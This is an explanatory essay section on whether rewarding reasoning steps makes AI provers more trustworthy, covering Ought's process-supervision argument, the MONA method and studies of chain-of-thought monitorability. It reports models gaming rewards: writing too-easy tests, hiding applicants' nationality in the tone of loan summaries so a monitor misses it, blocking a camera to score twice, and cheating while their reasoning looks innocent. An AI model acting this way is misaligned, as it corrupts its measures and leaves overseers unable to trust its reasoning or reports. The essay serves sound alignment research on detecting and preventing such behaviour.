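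## Whether rewarding steps makes reasoning more trustworthy

Audits and second judges can reveal that an accepted proof is unsound, but only after the prover has written it. A more ambitious hope is that rewarding steps will reduce a model's incentive to cheat. This argument applies to AI systems in general, and mathematics is mostly a convenient place to test it.

### The case for rewarding process

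Stuhlmüller and Byun made the argument in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), an essay for the research organisation Ought. They note that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. They want people to have the same kind of reason to trust AI systems. With a point added from Uesato and colleagues, the argument has four premises.

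1. A measured outcome is a stand-in for what people want, and it can't fully separate what is good from what seems good.
2. A capable system trained on that measure will eventually find the easiest way to raise it, which may be to corrupt the measurement.
3. People can divide a long task into short steps and judge whether each step makes sense, even if they can't judge the result.
4. If a step's reward depends only on that judgment, the step earns nothing extra for hidden effects on later results.

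Rewarding a model for approved steps gives it less incentive to get results by hidden means. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction, which could earn more reward by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, the assistant may still nudge them, but training doesn't favour the nudge because its later effects don't add to the reward.

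Lightman and colleagues also make a practical argument for step labels. Safer methods often make a system perform worse, a drawback known as an alignment tax, and developers may reject them for that reason. Lightman and colleagues call the tax negative for step labels because the labels improved their results. But they never trained a prover on the step scores, so they did not test whether such training changes a model's incentives.

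Proofs are well suited to step-by-step judging, because a proof exists to let a reader check an argument. It is harder to make the reward for a step depend only on whether that step is valid. When labels come from sampled completions, as in *Math-Shepherd*, they depend on whether those completions reach the correct final answer. Even when step scores measure validity, ordinary reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the rewards of all later steps too.

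Ought expected developers to drift in this direction. Developers can almost always improve a chosen measure by training all the parts of a system on it together, but the parts then no longer have meanings that people can check separately.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the premise about rewards into a training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. A judge scores each step when the model takes it and includes a forecast of how useful the step will be later. Training then raises that score alone:

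credit under MONA = immediate reward + judge's forecast of usefulness

credit under ordinary training = immediate reward + all later rewards

The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the judge.

The team at Google DeepMind tried this on a programming task. A model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. The judge scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The program's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed, so the model could get a higher reward by making the tests too easy. Some invented rewards show how the two methods treat tests that are too easy.

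| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Ordinary credit for tests | MONA credit for tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Too easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Unlike MONA, ordinary training gives the model an incentive to favour easy tests. Over ten runs of each method with Gemini 1.5 Flash, ordinary training earned more measured reward, but the programs it produced did worse on good tests that the team had held back. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the model could already solve most such tasks and the team told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

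In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In this synthetic data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and cash flow did 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet a monitor almost never caught it mentioning nationality. The model conveyed nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh teacher with $355 a year left after expenses as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but an otherwise identical English teacher as having "very little disposable income". With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and its decisions didn't depend on nationality.

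The last environment was a small grid on which an agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. When the team made the judge's forecasts noisier, agents had to plan further ahead to solve the task reliably, but there was still a range of planning lengths at which they did so without cheating.

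### What MONA costs and what it misses

MONA gives up some measured reward by design. This is harmless when the lost reward came from cheating, but MONA also discourages good strategies that the judge doesn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant.

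The same could happen with a proof. Suppose a prover starts its proof that 6 divides n³ − n, for positive n, by counting the ways to choose three people from n + 1. The count is (n − 1)n(n + 1)/6, or (n³ − n)/6, which must be a whole number, so 6 divides n³ − n. A judge that didn't foresee how the count would be used would give the first step a low score, and MONA would discourage it even though the proof succeeds. This seems a serious drawback when Lean can check the finished proof against a sound formal statement, because a surprising step can't harm the proof's validity.

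Farquhar and colleagues said in January 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. They proposed it for much more capable systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

MONA also can't stop a cheat that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. A circular step that the judge accepts and an empty sentence that a PRM rates highly are also single-step cheats. So are most of the tricks that provers learned in the experiments described earlier, so MONA would have prevented few of them. It would help more against tricks that take several steps, such as slipping in a loose definition of "divisible" early on so that the judge accepts a false conclusion later.

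The judge must forecast whether a step will help without seeing what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each loan summary by letting a frozen model make the decision and checking the result. The cheating returned because the model being trained learned to steer the frozen one through the summary's tone. Labels from sampled completions also score a step by what follows it, and the team explicitly rules them out. A judge of written proofs could meet the team's condition by reading a step and predicting whether it will help.

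### When the visible steps are not the real ones

The main objection to the safety case is that the steps a judge reads may not be the ones that produced the result. A language model does much of its work inside the network, and its text need not describe that work. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a model had to find how many face masks someone uses in two days. It correctly multiplied 3 by 2 and then by 2 again, but explained the last step by writing that "there are 2 days in a day". Rewarding better explanations could fix that sentence without changing how the model gets to 12.

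Rewarding steps could also teach a model to hide misbehavior. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in March 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can lead the model to keep misbehaving without showing it in its reasoning.

The later paper *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that a model's reasoning can become misleading even when the reward depends only on the output, and it describes two ways this happens. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may carry the habit over to its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking output more likely, because the output follows from the reasoning, so training reinforces both.

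Farquhar and colleagues found something similar by accident when they reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty in one loan experiment, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid nationality in the tone. They suspect it already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested the effect of a faulty reward alone. They trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the models were told to answer within a word limit but were rewarded only for exceeding it. In another, they were told to write correct code but were rewarded only for programs that passed some tests and failed others. By the end of training, the models cheated in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A monitor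 that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating attempts. On the word-limit task, the models mostly reasoned about staying within the limit, then wrote up to three times as much.

These rewards departed further from the instructions than a typical proof judge would, so the 18% may not carry over. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to satisfy a faulty judge without writing that it is doing so. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also found that ordinary reinforcement learning can raise the reward while the written reasoning contains little about the shortcuts behind the increase.

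Yan and Hewitt had some success making the cheating visible. They showed a language model attempts that had earned different rewards, asked it to guess what the reward favoured, and put the guess into the training prompts. Their two measures of how much the reasoning reveals rose by 24 and 42 percentage points on average. One model then wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution", so a monitor could see that it was still cheating.

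### Submitted proofs and private reasoning

How much this objection matters depends on what the text is for. Many current models reason at length in a scratchpad and then write a proof. The proof has to convince a reader regardless of who wrote it, and it can do so without describing how the prover found it. The scratchpad, however, is useful to an overseer only if it accurately records what led to the proof.

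Suppose a prover recalls the n³ − n proof from a textbook, or guesses the factoring after trying a few values of n, and then submits the four-step proof without mentioning this. The proof is as valid as if the prover had worked it out in order. People can still judge its steps, and rewarding valid steps still teaches the prover to write valid proofs. A proof doesn't have to include how it was found, and mathematicians often leave that out too.

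But the proof doesn't show whether the prover used a hidden method to produce it. If the prover had copied it from a solution file it was told not to open, the text would be the same. A trainer who cares about this needs other evidence, such as a log of the files the prover opened.

Now suppose the trainer also grades the scratchpad for neatness. While working on the theorem, the prover considers the claim that 3 divides n or n + 1, notices that it fails for n = 1, and tries something else. This is good mathematics, but it makes the scratchpad less tidy. The prover can raise its grade by making fewer false starts, by leaving them out, or by settling on an argument first and then writing a tidy account of it, and the grader can't tell which it did.

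In this case people can still read the steps, but they are approving only how the steps are presented. The reward no longer encourages the prover to reach its proof by the steps it shows, so a clean scratchpad is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The proof may still be correct, and a judge can check it separately.

Of the properties researchers have measured, brevity is the closest to neatness, and rewarding it had fairly mild effects. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for short reasoning that led to right answers. Another model rated from 0 to 4 how completely and clearly the reasoning accounted for the output. On difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested three smaller models and found that training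 for shorter reasoning mostly made it less faithful, but the models still acknowledged influences that had biased their answers about as often as before.

Grading for neatness could do more harm on hard theorems, where honest work involves many failed attempts. Yan and Hewitt review studies in which models hid their reasoning when a monitor penalised it or when the reward for the reasoning conflicted with the reward for the output.

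A trainer can also reward reasoning for being informative instead of for looking good. Anwar and colleagues generate several attempts at the same problem and score each attempt's reasoning by

log(probability of the output given its own reasoning / average probability of that output given each attempt's reasoning)

divided by the length of the output. The score is high when the reasoning makes this particular output much easier to predict. A separate penalty discourages the model from inventing a private code, by limiting how far the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning can change.

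The new training recovered 56% of the rating lost to brevity on the science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It also helped a monitor catch cheating by a coding model that had learned to hide it. The monitor's catch rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4% of cheats, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest attempts. That is a large improvement, but the monitor still missed most of the cheats.

The self-assessments that DeepSeek rewards are also submitted for grading. A judge can check whether the faults they list are real, but the trainer shouldn't treat them as a record of what the prover noticed while working.

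For a prover with a separate scratchpad, the simplest policy is to reward the proof and leave the scratchpad ungraded. The scratchpad is worth protecting because, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Leaving it ungraded gives the model one less reason to tidy it up, though habits learned from the proof reward can still spread to it. The UK's AI Security Institute lists text-based reasoning among the features of today's systems that help oversight but may not last. If future models don't reason in readable text, people could still check their proofs but would know much less about how the models found them.
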